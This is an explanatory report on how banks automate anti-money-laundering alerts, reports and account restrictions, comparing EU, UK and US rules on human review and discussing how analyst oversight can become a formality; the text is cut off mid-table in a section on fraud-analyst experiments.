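# Human review, accountability and appeal when anti-money-laundering decisions are automated

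## How an alert becomes a decision about a customer's account

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts, businesses or property until the money appears to have a lawful source. Governments leave much of the work of catching it to private firms. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks, payment companies and certain other businesses to know their customers, watch transactions and report suspected criminal money. Firms check who a customer is, what the account is for and where the money comes from, which is called customer due diligence. They also use transaction monitoring, the automated screening of payments and account behaviour for signs of laundering. A firm that suspects criminal money sends the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR), known in some countries as a suspicious transaction report. British firms send theirs to the National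 Crime Agency, and American firms send theirs to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

A computer can handle some AML reporting unaided. A US bank must generally file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains, and that decision depends only on the amount. A SAR depends on what the firm believes. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly by FinCEN and four banking regulators, sets out that a bank must file when the activity involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect something improper, for example that a customer has split up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 line. An automated rule can flag deposits close to the line, but they do not oblige the bank to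 file if nothing else points to evasion.

### From payment to report

Maria, an invented customer of a US bank, earns $3,200 a month and spends most of it. One Tuesday she receives $9,400 from a person who has never paid her before, and two hours later she sends $9,000 abroad. She has sold her car and is paying her brother's hospital bill, but the transactions would look the same if she were a "money mule", someone who lets criminals move money through their account.

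Detection usually begins with rules, which are fixed conditions written by staff. For instance, a rule might flag any account that passes on more than 80% of a large incoming transfer within a day. Maria's payment meets this condition, so the system raises an alert, which is a prompt to investigate and not a finding of wrongdoing. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, describe rules as the default in practice because supervisors can audit them, though fixed thresholds flag many harmless payments and lag behind new laundering methods.

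A statistical model learns from past cases which patterns tend to accompany laundering, and gives each transaction a score. The models that Nahimana and Gaba built used how much money an account had moved over the past hour, day and week, how many different people it had dealt with, and whether money left as fast as it came in. Someone at the firm still has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Chartis, a research firm, found in a survey that over 20% of banks had AI in full operation in AML transaction monitoring, and that traditional machine learning was much more widely used than newer kinds.

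AI agents use a language model to gather evidence, write up a case and recommend or make a decision. They mostly start work once there is an alert. *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, a PYMNTS interview with Madhu Nadig of the compliance-software company Flagright, describes a process in which rules still detect suspicious activity and agents then investigate it.

Triage, often called Level 1 review, is the quick first look at an alert. An analyst dismisses the alert, keeps the customer under observation or escalates the alert to a case. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), the analyst bases this choice on the rule or score behind the alert, the surrounding transactions, the customer's file, the firm's own policies and earlier cases. Rules can route alerts to the right queue, and a statistical model can rank them by risk. An AI agent can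 assemble the material and propose an outcome. Nadig described a mode in which some agents investigate and close low-risk alerts without an analyst.

The proposals are hard for outsiders to judge because banks keep real transaction data confidential. Torres and colleagues tested their design on artificial data. They made the language model cite a stored record for each claim, then altered a fact, such as a link to a risky counterparty, and checked whether the recommendation and the reasons changed to match. On scales from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations, 0.88 for how well the evidence supported its claims, and 0.62 for escalations. The escalation score combines the share of the system's escalations that were right with the share of cases needing escalation that it found. In this simulation, at least, the system was more reliable at citing valid records than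 at deciding which cases to escalate.

Maria's alert goes to investigation, or Level 2 review. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, analysts collect due-diligence files, account history, details of counterparties, devices and logins, and previous alerts. They then record their reasoning. Rules play little part at this stage, and a statistical model supplies only the score that started the inquiry. The new automation here is AI agents, which McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes as handling investigations from alert to case closure.

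Estimates of how long people take to review an alert differ widely. Nadig put the average at about five minutes. Help Net Security's *CSI announces two AI-powered AML compliance and fraud detection solutions* (2025) cites a Nasdaq report's range of 30 to 70 minutes, but the announcement comes from a company selling software that shortens the job. The two estimates may also measure different things. Having an agent search bank records faster would not help in Maria's case, because the bill of sale and the hospital's invoice are not in any of the bank's systems and somebody has to ask her for them.

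The file then goes to the reporting officer, the named person in a firm who decides whether to file a SAR (the "nominated officer" in UK law). An American firm generally has 30 calendar days to file after it detects the relevant facts, and up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. The threshold for filing is low, and the Bank Policy Institute, a research and lobby group for larger US banks, stresses that a SAR is neither a reflection of guilt nor a legal judgment that a crime took place. Firms have filed on weak grounds. Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a law firm's commentary, describes many reports that rested on cash activity, thresholds or conduct that was unusual but lawful. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which completing a SAR took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's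 estimate.

If the firm files a SAR, it is not allowed to tell Maria, since revealing the report can be the offence of tipping off. If it decides not to file, US rules do not require it to record why. FinCEN says that for firms that choose to record their reasons, a short statement is usually enough. This saves analysts paperwork, but it lets each firm decide how much of a record to keep when an alert is dismissed automatically.

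### From report to account

So far, the firm has not restricted Maria's account. A restriction is any limit on a customer's use of money. A hold stops a particular payment while the firm checks it, but the rest of the account still works. A freeze stops all money from leaving the account, so rent, wages and card payments all fail. Account closure is the firm's decision to end its relationship with the customer. Closing an alert or a case ends an inquiry and does not affect the account.

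Rules can impose any of these restrictions automatically, and a firm can also let a model's score or an agent's recommendation trigger them. Whether the firm should restrict an account is a separate question from whether it should file a SAR, which reports a suspicion to the authorities. According to a piece republished by the American Bankruptcy Institute, firms sometimes file a report without closing the account, or close an account without filing one.

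Firms still often tie the decisions together. Anthony (2026), in *Understanding Debanking*, describes institutions that close accounts once a customer has "too many" SARs. He attributes this to the penalties a firm risks if a customer it kept turns out to be a criminal. Anthony writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and wants Congress to cut back the reporting laws. But the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, describes the incentives the same way. The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes it as saying of banks that "all their incentives are toward closing accounts".

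Suppose Maria's bank treats two SARs as "too many" and automatically closes the account when the second is filed. She keeps sending money to her brother. FinCEN's guidance allows but does not require firms to report continuing activity in 90-day periods, and for firms that do, its timeline puts the first SAR at day 30 and the next at day 150. On that timeline, Maria loses her account within five months, although both SARs concern the same pattern with the same explanation. Each time, somebody considered whether there was reason to suspect her, but nobody considered whether the bank should keep her as a customer.

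Two reports on the same person are a fair reason for a bank to review the customer again, and a bank that keeps moving money for someone it has reported twice may be helping a criminal. Closing the account automatically skips that review. FinCEN says that firms need not conduct a separate review of a customer after filing a SAR, so the review may never happen unless a firm's own procedures provide for it.

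Fortune (2023) reports that there is no precise data on how often banks drop customers in this way, but that the New York Times had found more than 500 cases, including people who waited days or weeks for their money. These cases show how a closure can affect an innocent person, but they cannot be used to estimate a rate because they came from a search for people whom banks had dropped. JPMorgan, quoted by EMARKETER, says it closes accounts "only after appropriate review and consideration of the facts".

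### Two agents, two places for the analyst

Two products from autumn 2026 use agents in this sequence in very different ways. Starling, a British online bank, has deployed an agent that takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers. Starling built the agent into its core banking software, so it reads account data directly without waiting for other systems to send it. Bernadette Smith, the bank's chief customer and banking officer, expects this work to depend in future on such agents rather than on larger teams of analysts.

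The Paypers lists closure, escalation and a SAR as the possible outcomes of an alert in general. It is unclear which of these Starling's agent can decide on alone, because the bank has not disclosed the extent of human review. It also has not published alert volumes, false-positive rates or how long investigations previously took. The seventeen-second figure therefore shows speed, with no accompanying evidence of accuracy. Outsiders have some reason to want more information, because the UK regulator, the FCA, fined Starling £29 million in 2024 for failings in its financial crime controls.

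FIS, an American supplier of banking software, began offering its own agent to US banks in October 2026. The agent runs on Anthropic's language model, Claude, and Anthropic helped build the agent. FIS (2026) says that every output is a recommendation, that each statement links to its source record, and that no case can close without an analyst's explicit confirmation. The log keeps the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision, which would at least allow an auditor to see how often analysts depart from the recommendation. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* reports a similar promise from Genpact, a competitor, that its agent takes no regulated action without an analyst's approval.

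FIS also advertises projected savings at Amalgamated Bank, its design partner, of more than 90% on Level 1 review, about 98% on Level 2 investigation and more than 80% on writing SAR narratives. The bank compared its present workflows with what it expected the agent to do, and The Paypers (2026) points out that nobody has measured the savings in live use. In November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still described the 98% figure as a projection.

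The projection is hard to reconcile with the promise about analysts. A 98% cut would reduce a three-hour investigation to under four minutes. If that includes the time the analyst spends reading the file, the confirmation will be brief, and people who check a machine's work in a hurry tend to accept it. If not, the real saving is smaller. The release in which FIS first presented the agent, in May 2026, also contains conflicting messages. FIS's chief executive said that every bank wants "AI that acts, not just assists", while Anthropic's head of financial services said that every decision stays with the investigator.

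### Why most flagged customers are innocent

Most of the alerts that reviewers see will be false alarms, even with quite a good detection system, because launderers are rare. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its system flags 800 of the launderers and 1.5% of the other 999,000 customers, so 14,985 of the 15,785 customers it flags are not launderers.

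| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Innocent customers | 14,985 | 984,015 | 999,000 |
| Total | 15,785 | 984,215 | 1,000,000 |

The system catches four launderers in five and leaves 98.5% of innocent customers alone. Even so, of the 15,785 people it flags, 14,985 are innocent, or 95%. Write p for the share of customers who launder, s for the share of launderers the system flags and f for the share of innocent customers it flags. The innocent share of all flagged customers is then

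f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

With p at 0.1%, the first term in the denominator is much larger than the second. Halving f to 0.75% would spare about 7,500 people, but 90% of those still flagged would be innocent. If instead one customer in a hundred laundered money, only 65% of the people flagged by the original system would be innocent. A bank can tune its system, but it does not know how many of its customers are criminals and has limited control over that number.

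A false positive is an alert on a customer who has done nothing wrong, but "false-positive rate" has two meanings, and a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the system. Statisticians normally use the term for the share of innocent people whom a test flags, which is 1.5% in this example. The AML industry uses it for the share of alerts that are false, which is 95% here.

Published false-alert rates, in the industry's sense, run from 90% to 95% and above. The invented case falls in that range because of the inputs chosen for it, so the match does not confirm the published figures, which are poorly supported. FIS gives 90 to 95%, a 2023 figure it credits to the research company Datos Insights. The CSI announcement in Help Net Security gives "over 95%" and credits Celent, another research company. Nahimana and Gaba write that rates frequently exceed 90–95%, citing one source. None of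 these passages describes a sample of banks or defines a false alert, and FIS and CSI both sell software to people worried about false alerts.

Actual counts are scarcer. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, the surveyed banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing over 640,000 SARs. That is one SAR for every 25 alerts, so about 96% of alerts may have ended without a report. This is the closest figure here to a measured rate, but it relies on 2017 data and comes from a lobby group that wants lighter reporting duties. It also doesn't show how many customers were innocent, because several alerts can lead to one SAR, and banks can miss launderers or report innocent customers like Maria.

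In the same survey, among institutions that kept track, the median share of SARs that drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement was 4%. A later Bank Policy Institute release restated this as about 4% of all SARs filed, which a median across institutions cannot establish. EMARKETER gives the institute's finding as 5%. Even the original figure is weak evidence of how many reported customers were guilty, because investigators may use a report without contacting the bank.

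### Clearing a launderer, restricting an innocent customer

An automated system can fail by clearing someone who is laundering money, or by restricting someone who is not. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. In an experiment, Nahimana and Gaba tuned their models to raise an alert only when it was about 90% likely to be right, whereas the industry usually complains that most alerts are wrong. On a test set of 1.43 million artificial transactions, their best single model raised 72 alerts, and 64 were correct. But laundering made up about 0.1% of the whole dataset. If the test portion had the same share, it held about 1,400 laundering transactions, and the model missed roughly 19 out of every 20. Nahimana and Gaba warn against reading results on synthetic data as forecasts for a real bank, but any firm that sets an alert threshold faces the same trade-off.

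The kind of error a firm risks depends on which decisions it automates. An agent that can only close low-risk alerts cannot freeze an account, but its mistakes let criminal money through. A rule that holds payments or closes accounts based on a score puts innocent customers at risk. FIS requires an analyst to confirm before a case closes, which guards mainly against clearing a launderer too easily. A bank that adopts the agent still has to decide separately who may restrict an account.

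A firm is also more likely to hear about a wrongly frozen account than a wrongly cleared launderer. Maria, with her account frozen and the hospital waiting, will phone the bank the same day, but a launderer whom the system has cleared has every reason to keep quiet.

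## Deciding which steps require a person

Every firm that automates AML work must decide which steps software can take alone and which need a person. A firm can use the same risk score to move an alert up a queue, which the customer never notices, or to block her access to her wages. The law settles part of this choice, with different rules in the EU, the UK and the US, and leaves the rest to the firm.

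### What a mistake does at each step

When software wrongly clears an alert, the people harmed are mostly strangers to the bank who were victims of the fraud or trafficking that produced the money. The bank can reopen the file later, but by then the money may be out of reach. The argument for automating is that it reduces the number of alerts analysts must review. At the invented bank, 19 of every 20 people flagged are innocent, and reviewing them leaves analysts less time for the twentieth. Some alerts have an innocent explanation in the bank's records, such as a customer moving savings between two accounts in her own name. Software can reasonably clear those, provided people re-examine a random sample.

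A customer's risk level determines how closely the bank watches her and how much it asks about her money. If software raises the level wrongly, she answers more questions and waits longer for payments, and each later alert about her looks a little more serious than it should. The bank can correct the level quickly, but it will seldom revisit the decisions it made in the meantime. If software lowers the level wrongly, a launderer faces less scrutiny. Automation helps because the facts behind the level change constantly, and no staff could re-rate a million customers by hand after every change of address or unusual transfer. The recalculation can run without a person, but it is harder to decide whether a new level should change how the bank treats the customer before anyone has reviewed it.

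Speed matters most when the bank holds a payment, because a transfer can leave within seconds. The bank can still release the money later, but the harm from a hold grows with time. The hospital treating Maria's brother may accept an hour's delay but not a week's. An automated hold therefore needs a deadline by which an analyst must either release the payment or decide to keep holding it.

Freezing a whole account does far more damage, so a bank should be slower to automate it. If the invented bank froze every account that its system flagged, it would freeze 14,985 innocent customers to stop 800 launderers, or about 19 for each launderer. If employees reviewed all 15,785 flagged customers first, they would need about 1,300 hours at Nadig's average of five minutes each, which is less than a year's work for one employee. At 70 minutes each, the top of the Nasdaq range, they would need about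 18,400 hours, or eleven employees working 1,700 hours a year. A bank of that size can afford either, and it could hold the suspicious payments during the review.

Refusing or closing an account can harm the customer most, and it is hard to undo. By the time the bank admits a mistake, she may have missed a rent payment and had to give her employer new account details. Speed matters little, because the bank can hold suspicious money while somebody reviews the case. The best argument for automating closures is consistency, since customers who write persuasive letters get no advantage. But a person applying written criteria can achieve most of that consistency, and can also notice when the criteria don't fit. Accepting an ordinary new customer is different because she wants a quick answer and the bank continues to monitor her afterwards.

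A mistaken suspicious activity report (SAR) discloses an innocent person's finances to the authorities without her knowledge. The firm can send a correction, but it cannot undo the disclosure. Failing to file a SAR when one is needed harms the public in the same way as wrongly clearing an alert. Software can save a lot of time by gathering records and writing the narrative, which make up much of the work, while leaving the decision to the reporting officer. The duty to report depends on suspicion, and whether a machine could hold that suspicion is a question about who is accountable for the decision.

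### The EU's three conditions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), usually called the AML Regulation, applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027, and to football agents and clubs two years later. Article 76(5) lets firms make decisions by automated means, including AI, on three conditions.

Under the first condition, the system may process only data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which deals with customer due diligence, including transaction monitoring. An automated decision may therefore use identity documents, declared sources of income and payment history, but not data about the customer's shopping habits that the marketing department bought.

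Read literally, the data limit stops an automated system from applying rules like the one at Maria's bank, which closes an account after a second SAR. Firms make SARs under Chapter V, so the system could not use the number of earlier SARs, however relevant it was. The limit may also rule out using warnings from other banks, which firms may share under Chapter VI. The European Union also requires a firm to assess such a warning itself before acting on it against a customer, and lets firms share AI-generated information only if the AI was under adequate human oversight.

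The second condition is meaningful human intervention. Review is meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The condition covers decisions to start, refuse or end a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer), and to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence. A bank therefore needs a person involved in favourable decisions, such as relaxing its checks on a customer, as well as unfavourable ones, which protects the public as well as customers from careless decisions.

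This could be a heavy demand for banks that open accounts through an app without an employee seeing the application. It is unclear whether a person must look at every application. The listed decisions must be "subject to" human intervention, and a bank could argue that it complies by offering a review to anyone who asks. I find that reading weak for two reasons.

The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, and a review on request cannot do that for customers who never ask. The third condition already gives customers a right to challenge decisions, so the second would add little if it only required review on request. No court has yet applied the provision. A cautious bank would have a person review every refusal and closure before it takes effect, and take legal advice on acceptances.

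The third condition entitles the customer to obtain an explanation of the decision and to challenge it. It applies to every automated decision that Article 76(5) permits, including those not on the list of decisions that require human intervention, but it does not apply to SARs. Article 73 also forbids the firm to reveal that it assessed her transactions for a possible report, which limits how fully it can explain an account closure that followed such an assessment.

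The list in Article 76(5) does not cover temporary freezes. Suppose Maria banks in the EU, and her bank's system freezes her account because she looks like a money mule. She is an existing customer, so her transfers are not occasional transactions, and the bank has not ended the relationship. The article therefore does not require a person to review the freeze, although Maria may ask for an explanation and challenge it. If the freeze lasted for months, she could argue that the bank was in effect refusing to maintain the relationship, but the article sets no point at which a freeze becomes a refusal.

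The list also omits automatically cleared alerts, which leave the customer nothing to challenge. Other articles still restrict the software. Article 69 requires the firm to assess transactions against any relevant fact it knows, and Article 77 requires it to record the assessment, including what it considered, whether or not a report follows. Unlike an American bank, an EU bank whose agent investigates and clears alerts will therefore have to keep the agent's findings, generally until five years after the customer leaves.

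Articles 69 and 76(5) are also in tension. An earlier SAR on the same customer is plainly relevant, but on a literal reading an automated system is not allowed to use it. The simplest solution is to send alerts about previously reported customers to an analyst, who is not subject to that restriction.

### When a score is itself the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, already applies and covers some of what Article 76(5) leaves out. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it binds a firm even if the customer never invokes it. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person,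 if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

The Court's SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023 makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and an employee formally make the decision. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

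The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that "decision" has a broad meaning, and that a narrow one would leave people without protection. Under a narrow meaning, the agency would owe them no safeguards because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain the score because it had not seen how it was calculated.

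An AML risk score can fall under the same reasoning. Suppose a software company gives several banks a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a customer is a money mule. One bank investigates every customer who scores above 70 and closes a third of their accounts. Another closes nearly every account that scores above 90, with an analyst confirming each closure. At the first bank, the score triggers an investigation, and the analysts' findings determine the outcome. At the second, the score itself is probably the decision. If the software company calculates it on its own account, not merely on the bank's instructions, Article 22 applies to the company too, even though it has never dealt with the customer. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the second bank cannot be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having its analysts reject a few recommendations a month.

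A bank could object that SCHUFA concerned credit, where a lender is only protecting its own money, while a bank has a public duty to act against launderers. That duty is a good reason for a legislature to authorise automated AML decisions, but it does not show that a person took the decision. From July 2027, a bank that meets the conditions can rely on Article 76(5) as its authority. The freeze at two in the morning could then be lawful with no person involved at the start, if the data were within the limit and Maria could get an explanation and challenge the decision. Until then, the bank must rely on national law, the contract or her consent.

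### Uber's automated deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, brought in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, and deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud or a low rating.

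The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. According to CNIL, it considered the effect significant for both temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and permanent ones for low ratings, because drivers with blocked accounts could not work. In a Reuters story carried by Euronext, Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because, according to the same story, only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only low-rating deactivations in one year, so it leaves out the fraud suspensions.

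Banks should pay most attention to the temporary suspensions, because an automatic freeze works the same way. Software detects something suspicious, the person immediately loses her income or her access to it, and an employee looks at the case later, if at all. The comparison is limited because Uber contests the findings and has no AML duty to stop suspicious payments. The European Union's AML Regulation will require banks to refrain from transactions they know or suspect to be criminal, at least until they have reported them, so banks have a better claim than Uber to legal authority for acting fast. But they would struggle to argue that a freeze is too minor for Article 22 to apply.

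### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The new wording would list the circumstances in which firms may automate decisions, and a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. If they do, banks will find it easier to defend automatic account opening under the GDPR, but Article 76(5) will still separately require human intervention.

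The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, but ordinary AML monitoring does not appear to be among them. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, does not mention banks' transaction monitoring. It includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It also includes some uses by law enforcement, but according to a recital, these do not cover the analysis of information under AML law by the agencies that receive SARs.

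A bank that reused its AML score to set credit limits could bring the system into the high-risk class. The reuse would also be a problem from July 2027, when Article 76(4) of the AML Regulation begins to prohibit commercial use of personal data processed under that regulation.

### Britain offers a person afterwards

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been in force since February 2026. A firm may now generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, but it must tell the customer about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and give them access to human intervention.

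A British bank could therefore close Maria's account overnight without involving an employee until she complained. The EU's rule would require a person to take part in the decision itself. The difference matters most to customers who don't complain, perhaps because they speak little English or assume the bank has a good reason.

Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. Bank records contain a lot of it, since a payment to a clinic or a mosque can reveal either. A firm also may not take a significant decision by automated means alone if it relies, even in part, on "recognised legitimate interests" as its legal ground for processing the data. The Act created this ground, which seems suited to AML work because it includes preventing and detecting crime. A bank that wants to automate freezes therefore has to use another ground, such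 as its legal obligations, and should settle this before switching the system on.

Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and the firm must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long advised that human involvement must be active and more than token. A bank whose analysts approve every recommendation without examining it may therefore still owe its customers the safeguards for automated decisions.

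### The United States encourages the software

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22. The main development is a rule on AML programmes that FinCEN proposed in April 2026. FinCEN (2026) encourages institutions to consider machine learning and generative AI, but requires no particular technology because new tools may not suit smaller firms. It says institutions that experiment responsibly will face no additional risk of enforcement solely for using innovative technology. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), its director would consider whether a bank uses tools such as AI that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme when deciding whether to act against it.

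FinCEN's encouragement does not depend on a person reviewing the results. The fact sheet names four core parts of a programme: internal policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the US, and staff training. People would run and test the programme, but none of the four parts requires anyone to look at Maria's case before the bank acts.

In its proposal, FinCEN encourages firms to manage customer relationships case by case and wants account closures to be based on legitimate risks and the relevant facts. Automatically closing an account after a second SAR is hard to reconcile with that. FinCEN also tells firms to give higher-risk customers more attention than lower-risk ones, which supports letting software clear routine alerts. But it cautions against automatically dismissing patterns that look like split cash deposits without checking for a connection to other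 crime, such as drug trafficking.

The proposal would also generally reserve serious regulatory action for significant or systemic failures, once a bank had properly designed its programme. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction. An analyst wrongly clearing one launderer would rarely count as such a failure. A software fault is more likely to be systemic, because the software makes the same mistake in every similar case. FinCEN's examples of failure include a monitoring system that does not capture material volumes or types of transactions.

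At the same time, FinCEN may weaken a check on the software. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance on managing the risks of relying on models, and firms have complained that examiners may apply it to AML systems. FinCEN shares some of their concerns. It suggests that the guidance may be too burdensome and ill-suited to AML, and plans to work with the banking regulators on it. If examiners applied the guidance less strictly without asking for human review of individual cases, independent testing of the programme would become a much more important check.

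Comments on the proposal closed on 9 June 2026. The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued a final version, and three banking regulators have proposed matching rules, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), a legal commentary. There was still no final version on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a notice for a webinar sponsored by the software company Unit21, offered advice on preparing for one. On that timetable, the rule could not take effect before September 2027, two months after the EU's regulation.

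### Where the law leaves the choice to the firm

The table applies these rules to the steps in an AML case. The EU column assumes the literal reading of Article 76(5).

| Step | EU from July 2027 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing an alert | No person required, but the firm must record its assessment | No person required | No person required |
| Changing the level of due diligence | Person required | Person available afterwards if the effect is significant | No specific requirement |
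| Holding a payment or freezing an account | No person required by Article 76(5); customer may challenge | Person available afterwards if the effect is significant | No specific requirement |
| Refusing or closing an account | Person required | Person available afterwards | No specific requirement; FinCEN encourages case-by-case decisions |
| Filing a SAR | Not on the list, but the compliance officer submits the report | Nominated officer decides | Firm must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect |

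A bank operating in all three places could follow the EU column for closures and due diligence, which would usually satisfy the other two. For freezes it would have to go further, because none of the three requires a person to be involved before an account is frozen, and a freeze can leave an innocent customer unable to pay her rent within days. To fill this gap without losing the speed of automation, the bank could let software hold a suspicious payment at once, but allow only an analyst to extend the hold or freeze the rest of the account. Maria's transfer would then wait until an analyst came on duty, but her card would still work in the morning.

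## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

A rule that only an analyst may freeze or close an account protects a customer if the analyst sometimes disagrees with the software. The EU's duty of meaningful human intervention is based on the assumption that analysts will. But reviewers can drift into approving whatever the system proposes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The way a firm organises the work can make this much worse.

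### How reviewers come to agree with everything

The simplest reason review becomes a formality is a lack of time. At 20 minutes each, the invented bank's 15,785 alerts take about 5,260 hours, or roughly a year's work for three analysts. At five minutes each, one analyst can manage them. A bank that employs one analyst has therefore chosen a five-minute review, whatever its procedures require. In that time she can read the system's summary and little else, while 20 minutes would let her read the account history, draft a question to Maria and look up the person who paid her.

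Targets add to the pressure to skip proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an extreme case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had declared and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because management set targets that rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy.

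Disagreeing also tends to take more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A bank creates the same condition if reviewers using its case software can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph and get a supervisor's approval to reject one.

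The order in which the analyst sees the recommendation and the evidence also affects her judgment. If she reads "probable money mule, recommend closure" before she opens Maria's statement, $9,400 in and $9,000 out will look like confirmation. If she opens the statement first, she might think of a private sale and ask about it.

Long runs of false alerts also make the analyst less attentive. If alerts arrive in random order, she has about a one-in-three chance of reviewing 20 in a row that involve no launderer. She learns that dismissing an alert is nearly always right. An agent that proposes dismissing most alerts will also be right most of the time, so she gets used to agreeing with it.

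Fear can push an analyst the other way when she is deciding whether to restrict a customer. If she clears a launderer, she may have to defend the file to an examiner, but if she restricts an innocent customer, she may never hear about it again. Similarly, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates.

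Even good reviewers leave many innocent customers restricted. If reviewers at the invented bank clear 90% of the false alerts but also 10% of the true ones, the bank restricts about 1,500 innocent customers and 720 launderers, so two in three restricted customers are innocent.

Fear can make this worse without making anyone less skilled. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell two groups apart from the amount of evidence she demands before acting, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to analysts who work with AI. Write H for the share of flagged launderers whom reviewers restrict and F for the share of flagged innocent customers whom they restrict. Ability (d′) and threshold (c) are then

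d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The reviewers above have H = 90% and F = 10%, so d′ is about 2.56 and c is 0. More frightened reviewers might have H = 97% and F = 25%. Their d′ is the same, but c falls to about −0.6, which means they restrict on weaker evidence. They stop 56 more launderers and restrict about 2,250 more innocent customers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* argues that an AI recommendation can move the threshold as well, so two groups of reviewers with similar overall performance may make quite different mistakes.

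### What fraud analysts did with a score

Two linked experiments tested working analysts on real cases of suspected payment fraud at an online retailer. The job is similar to reviewing suspected money laundering because the retailer's model settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to people.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts judge 200 payments from the transaction data alone and 200 with the model's risk score as well. The analysts then judged 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 for each of three explanation methods. Each explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most. The experimenters chose equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, so guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time.

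In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same three analysts again on new cases. They used 500 payments per condition, kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per case | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds per case |
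|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 |

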